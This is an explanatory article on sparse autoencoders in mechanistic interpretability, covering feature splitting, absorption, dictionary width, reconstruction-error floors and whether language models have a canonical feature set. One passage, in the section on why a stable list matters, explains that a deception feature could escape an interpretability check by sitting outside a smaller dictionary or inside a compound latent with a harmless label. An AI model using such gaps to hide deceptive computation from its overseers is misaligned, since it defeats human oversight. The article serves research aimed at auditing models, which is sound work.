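# Feature splitting and whether language models have a canonical set of features

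## What would it mean for a language model to have a canonical set of features?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. A language model stores what it has computed about a text as long, unlabelled lists of numbers. Since 2023, many researchers have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to make these numbers readable. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few units from a long inventory it learns in training. People can then examine the units one by one, and some have a clear meaning. For instance, one fires on Arabic script and another on DNA sequences.

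The list of features an autoencoder finds depends on how researchers train it. If they make the list longer, several narrower features often replace a broad one, an effect called feature splitting. A general feature may also fail to activate on some cases that plainly belong to it, and two training runs can produce different lists. So it is unclear whether a language model has one correct list of features that better tools would find, or whether any such list partly reflects the tool.

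### Features as directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector at every layer. These vectors are called the model's activations. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that takes little compute to study, each vector has 768 entries.

A feature is a property of the input that the model itself represents or uses, such as "this text is in French", but this is hard to define precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which lets in arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second requires that people understand the feature, which excludes whatever a model has discovered and people have not. The third, which they used without committing to it, defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large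 network would reliably devote a neuron of its own. They concede that this is slightly circular. It also assumes much of what is in dispute, because the neurons of an ideal, very large network would already amount to something like a correct list of features.

Most work in the field assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Under this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly that feature is present. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

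Feature directions can overlap. Suppose a model has only two dimensions, and "French" has the direction (1, 0) while "law" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A French novel that has nothing to do with law, with French present at strength 2, gives the activation (2, 0). Projecting this activation onto the law direction gives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, although the correct reading for law is 0. Such false readings are called interference. Two features in a plane can avoid interference if their directions are at right angles, but a third direction can't be at right angles to both.

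Superposition is when a model represents more features than it has dimensions. It works because most features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest example, in which two features share a single number. The first feature pushes the number up by 1 and the second pushes it down by 1, so the sign shows which feature is present unless both are present and cancel out. If each feature appears independently on one token in a hundred, they cancel out on one token in ten thousand, and a readout that clips negative values to zero recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. A linear readout recovers only half, however rare the features are. A linear probe (a linear classifier trained to detect one property) can therefore score badly on a feature that the model does represent.

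Networks learn such arrangements through training. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When all five features were common, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Real models have far more room, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how much of the toy result carries over to real models.

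### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

Neurons were the first candidates for the units of a network. A neuron is one entry of a vector to which the network applies a nonlinear function entry by entry. This step gives the individual entries a special status, and a researcher can list them all without further tools. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition may explain this, because if features outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron.

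Recovering the features then means working out a long list of strengths from a shorter vector. In general that problem has no single solution. It becomes tractable if only a few of the strengths are above zero, and sparse autoencoders rest on this assumption. They have two parts:

f = σ(Ex + b)  (the encoder)

x̂ = Df + c  (the decoder)

Here x is an activation with n entries, and f is a list of m numbers, where m is usually larger than n. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E, adds an offset b, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero, which gives f. The decoder multiplies each nonzero entry of f by a learned direction, the matching column of the matrix D, then adds up the results and a second offset c to give x̂, its reconstruction of x. A row of E and the matching column of D form a latent. The row determines when the latent fires, and the column is the direction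 it adds to the reconstruction. The set of all latents is the dictionary.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss as small as possible over a very large sample of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows when more latents fire or when they fire more strongly. The constant λ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity.

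Common sparse autoencoders differ in how they enforce sparsity. A ReLU autoencoder sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the rest. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest values for each token and discards the others, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero, and penalises the number of latents that remain active. The later designs partly address a defect of the ReLU autoencoder, whose penalty also shrinks values that should stay large and so makes the reconstruction worse.

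A dictionary for the two-dimensional model above could have three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0) for French, (0.6, 0.8) for law and (−1, 0) for computer code, encoder rows (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (−1, 0), and offsets of zero. A French contract produces the activation (2.6, 0.8). The first latent then receives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the second receives 1, and the third receives −2.6, which the ReLU turns into 0. The decoder adds 2 × (1, 0) and 1 × (0.6, 0.8) and recovers (2.6, 0.8) exactly. The encoder row for law differs from the law direction, which removes the interference. On the French novel at (2, 0), the row gives 0, where the plain projection gave 1.2.

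A dictionary's width is the number of latents it contains, which is three in the example. Its L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one token, which is two on the French contract. In practice, width is much larger than L0. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Over this 128-fold increase in width, L0 rose only from 35.2 to 43.9, while the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14.

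### Latents and features

Much of the literature, including the work of Bricken and colleagues, calls the units of a sparse autoencoder "features". That usage assumes an answer to the main question. This section calls those units "latents" and uses "feature" only for part of what the language model represents. Whether a given latent matches a given feature has to be tested.

The French contract shows how they can differ. A different dictionary might contain one latent that points along (2.6, 0.8) and rebuilds the same activation by itself, at a value of about 2.72. If the penalty is on the sum of the values, this description has a lower penalty than the first, 2.72λ against 3λ. Its loss is lower whether or not the model treats "French legal text" as a unit, because the loss does not depend on what the later layers do with the activation.

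Tests of individual latents can still be convincing. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model and trained an autoencoder with 4,096 latents on the model's 512 neurons. Text in Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens, but it accounts for 81% of the tokens on which one of these latents fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. When they ablated the latent (subtracted its contribution and ran the rest of the model), the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. The autoencoder was not trained on those predictions, so this is good evidence that the latent tracks something the model uses. The match with Arabic script is imperfect, because the latent sometimes does not fire on the Arabic prefix "al-" and another latent for Arabic script fires instead.

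As a control, they also shuffled the weights of the same model, which destroys what it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the result. The dictionary still had latents. Many fired on a single token such as "file", and others fired on seemingly arbitrary pieces of familiar contexts such as computer code. An autoencoder will therefore produce latents for almost anything, so their existence alone is not evidence for features.

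Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. The lowest is that an activation carries some information about a property, and the highest is that an account in terms of features correctly predicts what the model would do in new circumstances. Claims that a list of features is the correct one belong mainly to the third level, identification, which requires the data to determine the features' directions, apart from their order, sign and scale. Reading a property accurately is not enough to meet this requirement, because many different dictionaries may still fit the activations equally well.

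### Unique, complete and atomic

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return" if the dictionary's size were unlimited, and they called these the "true features". In their view, the true features form clusters with similar directions, and a small dictionary represents each cluster with one less specific latent. Splitting would then be harmless and even useful, because a small dictionary would summarize a large one and the exact width would matter little. They took no position on whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

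Leask and colleagues stated this hope precisely enough that experiments can provide evidence against it. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic.

Uniqueness means that there is only one such set, ignoring trivial changes such as listing the latents in another order, or doubling a direction and halving its values. Two dictionaries would count against uniqueness if they did equally well on the same activations but contained different latents, for example because their training started from different random numbers.

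A set of features is complete if it includes everything the model represents. If adding a latent from another dictionary improves the reconstruction, the first dictionary was missing something. The same is true if a probe reliably finds a property in the activations that no combination of the dictionary's latents expresses.

Atomic units have no meaningful parts. A latent for "blue square" is not atomic if it breaks down into "blue" and "square" and the model also represents those two separately. The separate representation matters because any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. A decomposition therefore counts against atomicity only when there is some independent reason to regard the pieces as real.

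Some of these conditions are easy to meet. For example, the 768 coordinate axes of GPT-2 Small's activations reconstruct every activation exactly, so in one sense they leave nothing out, but they are useless as units because each axis mixes many features. A dictionary can also fail a condition because of how it was trained, so its failure does not by itself show that the model has no canonical set.

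Some researchers have recently become hopeful about neurons again. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in an essay of 15 October 2026 and argued that most neurons have one main meaning. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret 1.7% of the neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023, and he now puts the share with a single main meaning at about 70% in a random sample of 500. He interprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of pointed shapes.

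Neurons would easily satisfy uniqueness, since they are part of the model and don't require training a dictionary. The other two conditions remain open, and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raises objections that bear on both. He doubts that describing each neuron's main meaning can guarantee a complete picture, because neurons may do something different in combination. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he also thinks the essay is too generous about what counts as a single meaning. "Pointed shapes" may be one feature or a label that covers several.

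### Why a stable list matters

Suppose someone explains why a model refused a request by naming the features that were active and tracing how they led to the refusal. The explanation leaves nothing out only if no unnamed feature also played a part, which requires a complete list of features. A second group can check the explanation only if their own analysis finds the same features, which requires the set to be unique. If the features are compounds of simpler ones, the explanation may be correct but still hide the step that caused the refusal.

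Whether a canonical set of features exists matters most for claims about what a model does not do. Elhage and colleagues wanted to enumerate all of a model's features so that they could make claims about every one of them. They had in mind claims of the form "no deception feature takes part in this computation". They did not expect to show that a model has no deception feature at all, since any model that represents the world well will represent deception too. A researcher who checks whether a deception feature takes part in a computation using a dictionary of 16,000 latents has checked only those latents. The relevant feature may not appear until the dictionary has 100,000 latents, or it may be part of a compound latent with a harmless-sounding label.

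Other uses don't require a canonical set. To detect one named property, or to push a model's output in one direction, a researcher needs only a latent that works, and can test it against labelled examples or the model's output. Leask and colleagues recommend training dictionaries of several widths and using whichever suits the task.

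## What happens to the features when the dictionary grows?

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on their one-layer model, with widths from 512 to 131,072 latents. The 512-latent dictionary has a single latent for base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, three latents cover the same strings. One fires mostly on letters and another on digits. The third, which was harder to interpret, fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. It fired strongly on "ICAg", which is three spaces in base64, and the other strings it fired on decoded to readable text, usually computer code.

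Latents for mathematical text also split this way. A small dictionary has one broad latent for it, and a larger dictionary has several for particular kinds of mathematics. This fits the conjecture that a small dictionary summarizes narrower features the model already has. But the extra latents may instead lower the training loss without matching anything the model represents. The third base64 latent favours the conjecture, because an autoencoder could hardly distinguish strings by what they decode to unless the activations already carried that information.

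Growing the dictionary also adds latents for concepts that smaller dictionaries leave out. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of three widths, the widest with 33.5 million latents, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The larger dictionaries have latents for individual chemical elements that the smaller ones lack. The rarer a concept is in the text, the wider the dictionary has to be to have a latent for it.

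Frequency matters so much because the training loss is an average over tokens, and a latent lowers it only on tokens where it fires. Suppose a latent removes 10 units of squared error each time it fires. If its concept appears on one token in a thousand, the average error falls by 0.01. If the concept appears on one token in a billion, the average falls by only 0.00000001. Splitting a latent for the more common concept might save just 0.1 units each time the concept appears, but that still lowers the average by 0.0001, ten thousand times as much as adding a latent for the rare concept. A dictionary can therefore split common concepts many times before it has any latent for a rare one, however distinct the rare concept is to the model.

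Dictionaries trained on artificial data show the same bias. In an experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents on them. When some directions were much more common than others, two widely used autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9% of the directions, and almost all of these were among the most frequent. The same dictionaries explained 71% of the variance, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the directions. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance at each of the three widths, yet Templeton and colleagues expected them to be orders of magnitude short of the model's full set of features.

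### Counting splits

A few striking examples can't show how common splitting is. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured it on a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a token. They studied the Gemma 2 model with about two billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders from Gemma Scope, an open collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models.

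They use k-sparse probing, in which a probe takes only k latents as input. They choose the latents by training a first probe on the whole dictionary, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and keeping the k latents with the largest weights. They then train a second, ordinary probe to detect the letter from those k values alone and test it on tokens held back from training. They repeat the procedure for every k from 1 to 15.

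The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that really start with the letter) and recall (the share of tokens starting with the letter that the probe flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Increasing k from 1 to 2 adds little to F1 if one latent already tracks the letter well, but raises it sharply if two latents divide the letter between them. Chanin and colleagues count a split whenever one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03.

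The letter L is a clear case of feature splitting in one layer-0 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L". A probe that uses both latents does noticeably better than one that uses a single latent. For the letter N in the same dictionary, adding a second latent makes almost no difference.

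If 85% of the L tokens were lower-case and each latent fired on exactly the L tokens of its own case, the lower-case latent alone would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.85, and so an F1 of 0.92. Adding the upper-case latent would raise F1 to 1, a jump of 0.08. Chanin and colleagues saw jumps of 0.05 to 0.1 in the real cases they inspected and set the threshold of 0.03 by eye to catch them.

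The 0.03 threshold misses small splits. If a latent with no false positives covers a share r of the cases, adding the rest raises F1 by (1 − r)/(1 + r), which exceeds 0.03 only when r is below about 0.94. The measure therefore can't detect a latent that takes over less than about 6% of a letter's tokens. Latents for single words, which can displace a general first-letter latent (an effect called absorption), will usually be far below that limit. So the measure can detect a split into a few large parts, but not a general latent losing its cases one word at a time.

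Splitting also depends on sparsity. Across the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found more splits per letter at lower L0, where the autoencoder uses fewer latents per token. The number of latents for a letter can therefore change with the autoencoder's sparsity, even when the language model stays the same.

Chanin and colleagues don't consider a split like the one for L a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to identify and some tasks call for one latent while others call for two. The split also reflects a real difference in the model's input, because the two cases are different tokens. But the F1 scores can't settle whether "starts with L" is one feature or two. The probe measures how well the latents pick out a category that people chose in advance, so it would not reveal a split that matches no named category.

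### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, a way to compare dictionaries without labels. They take two dictionaries of different widths trained on the same activations, move latents from the larger into the smaller, and record how the reconstruction error changes. Each moved latent keeps its encoder row and decoder direction, so it fires on the same tokens as before and adds the same vector.

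The change in error shows whether the smaller dictionary already had the information. Suppose the smaller dictionary exactly rebuilds the French novel's activation from the earlier two-dimensional example, (2, 0). If the larger dictionary's latent for French is transplanted, it adds another 2 in the same direction, so the reconstruction becomes (4, 0) and the squared error rises from 0 to 4. If the smaller dictionary has nothing for a concept, the transplanted latent supplies the missing information and the error falls.

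Testing every combination of latents would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues use a shortcut. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they compute the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and every decoder direction in the smaller one, and keep the highest value. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. If the highest value is below a threshold, they call the latent novel. If it is above, they call it a reconstruction latent, meaning that it represents information the smaller dictionary already captures.

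They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 Small because latents with a similarity below that value tended to lower the error when added, while latents above it tended to raise it. For Gemma Scope, the switch from lowering to raising the error came at 0.4. In the two-dimensional example, the directions for French and law have a similarity of 0.6, so a law latent would count as novel under the first threshold and as a copy of the French latent under the second. Both thresholds are far above chance, since two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. But the similarities form a continuous range, so the count of novel latents depends on where researchers set the threshold.

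Leask and colleagues swap reconstruction latents for latents in the smaller dictionary, because only adding them would duplicate what is already there. They link a latent in the smaller dictionary to one in the larger dictionary whenever their similarity exceeds the threshold. Latents connected by any chain of links form a group, and the researchers replace the group's old latents with its new ones in a single step. A group with one old latent and two new ones is a split of the kind Bricken and colleagues described. Other groups link one new latent to several old ones, a first hint that some latents in large dictionaries are compounds.

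Leask and colleagues moved step by step from a dictionary with 768 latents to one with 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups. Each addition raised L0, because more latents could fire, and the swaps lowered it on average. The swaps' effect on the error is less clear. Leask and colleagues say the swaps lower it on average along this path, but in a separate breakdown of individual swaps, they generally raise it.

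Adding every latent below the threshold from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent dictionary lowered the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%, from 2.72 to about 2.45. The full 1,536-latent dictionary has an error of 2.22, so the swaps must together lower the error, even if many of them raise it when made alone. This is presumably because the larger dictionary's latents were trained to work as a set. On this count, about half of the improvement comes from capturing information the smaller dictionary missed, and half from representing what it already captured in finer detail. Part of the improvement may also come from the larger dictionary's higher L0, which is 39.5 compared with 35.2.

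### What the smaller dictionaries leave out

Of the 1,536 latents in the second dictionary, 657 (43%) have no close counterpart in the first. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. Leask and colleagues compared the reconstruction errors of both dictionaries on tokens where this latent fires and on tokens where it doesn't:

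| Dictionary | Error where the latent is silent | Error where it fires | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |

The smaller dictionary has higher error everywhere, so higher error on "make sure" would mean little by itself. But its disadvantage grows from 0.48 to 0.77 on the tokens where the missing latent would have fired. The average over all 657 latents shows a similar pattern.

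Most of the 657 latents reflect the greater width rather than ordinary variation between training runs. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same width as a control, 94% of the latents had a counterpart above the 0.7 threshold, so only 6% would count as novel. The Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 latents showed the same overall pattern with the lower threshold, so the result is unlikely to be specific to GPT-2 Small.

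The missing information also affects the language model's predictions. Leask and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with each dictionary's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. On a scale where 0% is the performance with every activation replaced by the average activation and 100% is the original model's performance, the 768-latent dictionary scored 87.6% and the 98,304-latent dictionary scored 97.0%.

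This is strong evidence that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, but weaker evidence about what they lack. A latent that lowers the error could be a feature, a fragment of one, or a mixture of several, and the stitching test cannot distinguish these cases. The test also cannot show that a dictionary is complete, because it only finds omissions that a larger dictionary fills. It leaves open whether a wide enough dictionary would have no omissions.

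For a few models, researchers can check a dictionary's completeness against a known inventory. Shi and colleagues describe work by Karvonen and colleagues on a transformer trained to predict chess moves, in which linear probes recovered the board state almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98. When a single latent had to identify each property of the board, the best dictionary score was 0.48. When several latents could share a property, and any one of them firing counted as a detection, the best score was 0.85. The two dictionary scores are not strictly comparable, but splitting would produce such a gap, since much of the information would be present but divided among narrow latents. The remaining gap, from 0.85 to 0.98, reflects information that the probes find in the activations but the selected latents don't capture.

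A wider dictionary isn't reliably better for finding a single latent that tracks a given property. Leask and colleagues tested their GPT-2 dictionaries on eight labelled datasets, including the sentiment of Amazon reviews and the language of a text, using probes restricted to the best single latent. Accuracy rose with width on only some of the datasets. A wider dictionary may contain a latent for the property that the narrower one lacked, or it may have split the latent that previously tracked it.

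### Does the error have a floor?

Each doubling of the dictionary reduces reconstruction error by less than the one before. In the GPT-2 series, going from 768 to 1,536 latents cut the error by 18%, and going from 49,152 to 98,304 cut it by 6%. If the improvement eventually stops while the error is still large, no dictionary of this type could be complete, however many latents it had.

Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors of open dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a larger relative of the model in the first-letter experiments. Shi and colleagues give the result as

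fraction of variance unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^−0.317

With 16,384 latents, the second term is 0.125 and the dictionary leaves 31% of the variance unexplained. With 1,048,576 latents, the second term is 0.033 and the unexplained share is 22%. Making the dictionary 64 times wider therefore reduces the unexplained share by about nine percentage points. Halving the second term again takes roughly nine times as many latents, and the first term never shrinks. According to this formula, a billion latents would still leave 19% unexplained.

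The constant 0.186 is an extrapolation, however, and depends on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape beyond the widths measured. A curve with no floor, 0.311 × (width/16,384)^−0.084, agrees with the fitted formula at 16,384 and 1,048,576 latents, and differs from it by about one percentage point halfway between them (on a logarithmic scale). At a billion latents, this second curve would leave 12% unexplained and would still be falling towards zero. Precise measurements could rule out this particular curve, but not every curve that looks flat in the measured range and falls later.

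Even a real error floor would depend on the method, because some of the error comes from the autoencoder. ReLU autoencoders cause shrinkage, and many dictionaries contain dead latents, which never fire and so add nothing to the effective width. A better encoder or a different sparsity rule could lower the floor without any change in the language model.

The unexplained part also need not consist of features. Gao and colleagues, too, needed a constant term to fit the errors of their dictionaries, and suggested that activations contain a component with no structure. They trained dictionaries on random noise with the same number of dimensions to see how an autoencoder handles such a component. The error fell with width to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 Small, so doubling the width removes about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on GPT-2's activations. If activations contain some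 noise, most of the error will fall quickly as the dictionary widens, and then the decline will appear to stall. A curved feature could also slow the decline, because covering it more finely takes more and more latents.

Part of the residue seems to be structured, though. Engels and colleagues could predict some of the error vector from the activation with a linear map. At a fixed L0, this predictable part shrank as the dictionaries became wider, while the rest stayed roughly constant. The size of one dictionary's error on a given token also predicted the size of another's, so larger dictionaries mostly have large errors in the same contexts as smaller ones. These results are consistent with growth gradually recovering one kind of missing structure and leaving another. They don't identify the second kind, which could be noise, features that a sparse sum can't express, or something the autoencoder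 introduces.

### Splitting without finer structure

A falling error is often taken as a sign that the new latents have found something. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, constructed a case in which this inference fails. Their artificial activations have 100 dimensions and form two clusters:

x = ±μ + noise

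A coin flip decides the sign of μ, a vector of length 2, and the noise in each dimension is an independent Gaussian value with standard deviation 1. The choice of cluster is the only structure in the data. The clusters are well separated, so a point's position along μ is enough to identify its cluster more than 95% of the time.

The ideal dictionary for these data has two latents, one pointing along μ and the other along −μ. For each value of the penalty constant λ, Makelov and colleagues searched for the encoder scale and offset that gave this dictionary its lowest loss. They compared it with an untrained dictionary of 1,000 latents, whose encoder rows were random points drawn from the same two clusters and scaled. The decoder directions were the same vectors with their length set to 1, and all latents shared one offset. The random dictionary had the lower loss for every λ up to about 7.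 Above that value the comparison is no longer meaningful, because the penalty is so high that the ideal dictionary fires on fewer than 2% of the points.

This result comes from the noise, which has an expected squared length of 100, while the cluster centre has a squared length of only 4. Representing the two clusters perfectly therefore removes little of the error. With 1,000 random directions, some will partly align by chance with the noise in a given activation. The projection of the noise onto one random direction is a Gaussian value with standard deviation 1, and the largest of 1,000 such values is typically about 3.2.

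Suppose an activation has projection z onto a latent's direction and the latent fires with value v. The squared error along that direction falls from z² to (z − v)², and the penalty adds λv. The best choice is v = z − λ/2, which lowers the loss by (z − λ/2)². With λ = 2, the ideal latent at z = 2 lowers the loss by 1, while a random latent that happens to have z = 3.2 lowers it by about 4.8. This calculation assumes an encoder that picks the best latent and value for each activation, which a real encoder only approximates, but it shows why describing noise can lower the loss more than describing clusters.

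More data would not help, because the random dictionary doesn't depend on the training sample and so can't overfit it. Makelov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on these activations. Training reliably found the two clusters when the autoencoder had only two latents and λ was between 1 and 3, but with many latents it reliably produced solutions that used many of them. Although the data contain just two clusters, a researcher who saw only the widths and the losses would conclude, correctly, that the two broad latents had split into a large family of narrower ones and that the split had improved the description.

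The example shows that a lower loss is not evidence of finer structure. It doesn't show that the splits in language models are spurious, because real activations are not two clusters with noise around them. Still, it somewhat weakens the stitching results, since a novel latent that lowers the error might describe either a missing concept or a frequent chance pattern in the noise. This doubt doesn't apply to the "Make sure" latent, which has a clear meaning, but Leask and colleagues didn't establish a meaning for each of the other 656.

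Makelov and colleagues found a similar split in GPT-2 Small. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The correct name comes either first or second in the opening clause, and the model uses this two-valued property to avoid the repeated name. The researchers trained autoencoders on these sentences alone and examined an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier tokens) that helps to produce the answer. At the point where the head selects which name to copy, ten or more latents shared the property. Each fired on a small set of sentences with the same word order, the sets hardly overlapped, and the researchers could find no clear meaning in any of them.

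Makelov and colleagues built a second dictionary from labelled sentences, which describes the same property much more briefly, with one vector for each word order. When they exchanged one vector for the other, in more than 80% of cases the model made the same prediction as when they inserted its real activations from a sentence with the other order. Two vectors therefore capture most of what matters about word order for the model's behaviour on this task.

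Randomness in training doesn't fully explain the extra latents. When Makelov and colleagues repeated the training with other seeds and other samples of sentences, the position latents resembled the earlier ones more than would be expected by chance. The narrow latents may therefore reflect some real regularity in the activations that nobody has named yet. Makelov and colleagues allow for this, and note that a two-valued property need not be part of the best sparse description of the model's state. One could test this by ablating the narrow latents one at a time and checking whether they affect the model's output differently. Shi and colleagues found no study that had established such a difference.

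The base64 latents come closer to meeting that standard, because they separate cases in which the model has to make different predictions. Bricken and colleagues found that the letter latent and the digit latent promote nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent makes another digit less likely. Tokenization explains the difference. If an "8" had followed a "7", the model would have received the single token "78", so a "7" that stands alone indicates that the next character is not a digit.

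## Why does a general latent fail to fire on some of its own cases?

When a latent for the letter L splits into an upper-case and a lower-case latent, both are easy to describe. Chanin and colleagues also found a less orderly kind of split. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a general latent fires on most tokens that start with S, and a narrower latent fires on the word "short". Only the narrower latent fires on "short", and this exception can't be predicted from how the general latent behaves on other words. They called this feature absorption, where a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent carries its direction there.

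Absorption involves a parent feature and a child feature that is present only when the parent is, though the parent can appear without the child. For example, "short" is a child of "starts with S". An autoencoder with one latent for each feature has to fire two latents on "short". If the decoder direction of the "short" latent also includes the direction for "starts with S", one latent is enough. The reconstruction stays the same and the sparsity penalty falls.

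### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues proved this for a simple case. Let w1 be the direction for "starts with S" and w2 the direction for "short". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. An activation is 0 if neither feature is present, w1 for an S word other than "short", and w1 + w2 for "short". The last two occur with probabilities p10 and p11. Now take a family of dictionaries with two latents and no offsets, in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

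- S latent: encoder row w1 − δw2, decoder direction w1
- "short" latent: encoder row w2, decoder direction w2 + δw1

With δ = 0, each latent matches one feature. With δ = 1, absorption is complete. A ReLU autoencoder from this family gives the following values:

| Activation | S latent | "Short" latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w1 | 1 | 0 | w1 |
| w1 + w2 | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)w1 + w2 + δw1 = w1 + w2 |

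The reconstruction is exact for every δ, so only the sparsity penalty can distinguish these dictionaries. If the penalty is the sum of the latents' values, its expected size is

p11(2 − δ) + p10

The penalty falls steadily as δ grows. Suppose 25% of activations contain the parent and 5% contain both parent and child, so that p10 = 0.20 and p11 = 0.05. The penalty is then 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. Any positive weight λ on the penalty therefore favours absorption.

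Part of this gain comes from a loophole. A dictionary can always shrink a latent's value by lengthening its decoder direction, and the direction w2 + δw1 gets longer as δ grows. Researchers often close the loophole by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1. The "short" latent then needs the value √(1 + δ²) instead of 1, and the expected penalty becomes

p11(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p10

With full absorption, the penalty is 0.05 × 1.41 + 0.20, or about 0.27. The saving shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03, but the penalty still keeps falling as δ rises from 0 to 1.

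As Shi and colleagues point out, the proof compares dictionaries within one family, so it does not show that the dictionary with the lowest possible loss absorbs. For these three activations, however, no dictionary that reconstructs exactly with decoder directions of length 1 has a lower loss than full absorption. The values of its active latents must add up to at least the length of the vector they rebuild, which is 1 for w1 and √2 for w1 + w2, and full absorption matches both minimums.

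That argument no longer holds in realistic cases. If a third feature appears independently of the other two, reaching the minimum requires a separate latent for every combination of features. A dictionary of limited width can't hold that many latents, and the best compromise depends on its width and how often each combination occurs. For a real language model, then, the proof shows that there is pressure towards absorption but doesn't determine what training will produce.

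The two directions in the proof don't overlap, so superposition doesn't cause the effect. The activations contain the parent feature on every S word, including "short", so the exception for "short" comes only from the dictionary.

### Absorption in artificial data

Chanin and colleagues tested whether training finds such solutions. They built activations from four features with directions at right angles in 50 dimensions. One feature was present 25% of the time and the other three 5% of the time each. When all four appeared independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. They then let one of the rarer features, the child, appear only with the common one and kept its overall frequency at 5%, which gives the probabilities used above. After training, the common feature's latent fired only when the child was absent, and the child's latent had a decoder direction that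 combined both features. The latents for the two independent features still recovered them perfectly.

Absorption is often partial when the parent's strength varies. In a second experiment, the parent's strength varied around 1 while the child's stayed fixed. When both were at strength 1, the child's latent was 1.27 and the parent's was 0.22, where a perfect dictionary would have given 1 and 1. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, its latent stopped firing. These values fit the family above with δ at about 0.78 and decoder directions of length 1, since √(1 + 0.78²) is 1.27 and 1 − 0.78 is 0.22. The child's latent adds a fixed amount of the parent's direction, so the parent's latent has to supply the rest. Because the parent's latent can only add to the reconstruction, absorbing somewhat less than the whole parent leaves room for that correction.

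This can also happen without a strict hierarchy. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the activation of the parent's latent still fell from 1 to 0.67 whenever the child was present. This matters because few concepts in ordinary text form perfect hierarchies.

### The word "short" in Gemma 2 2B

For the language model, Chanin and colleagues used prompts that list a few words with their first letters and end with a word whose first letter the model must supply. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. They scored the model's answer by the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25 letters.

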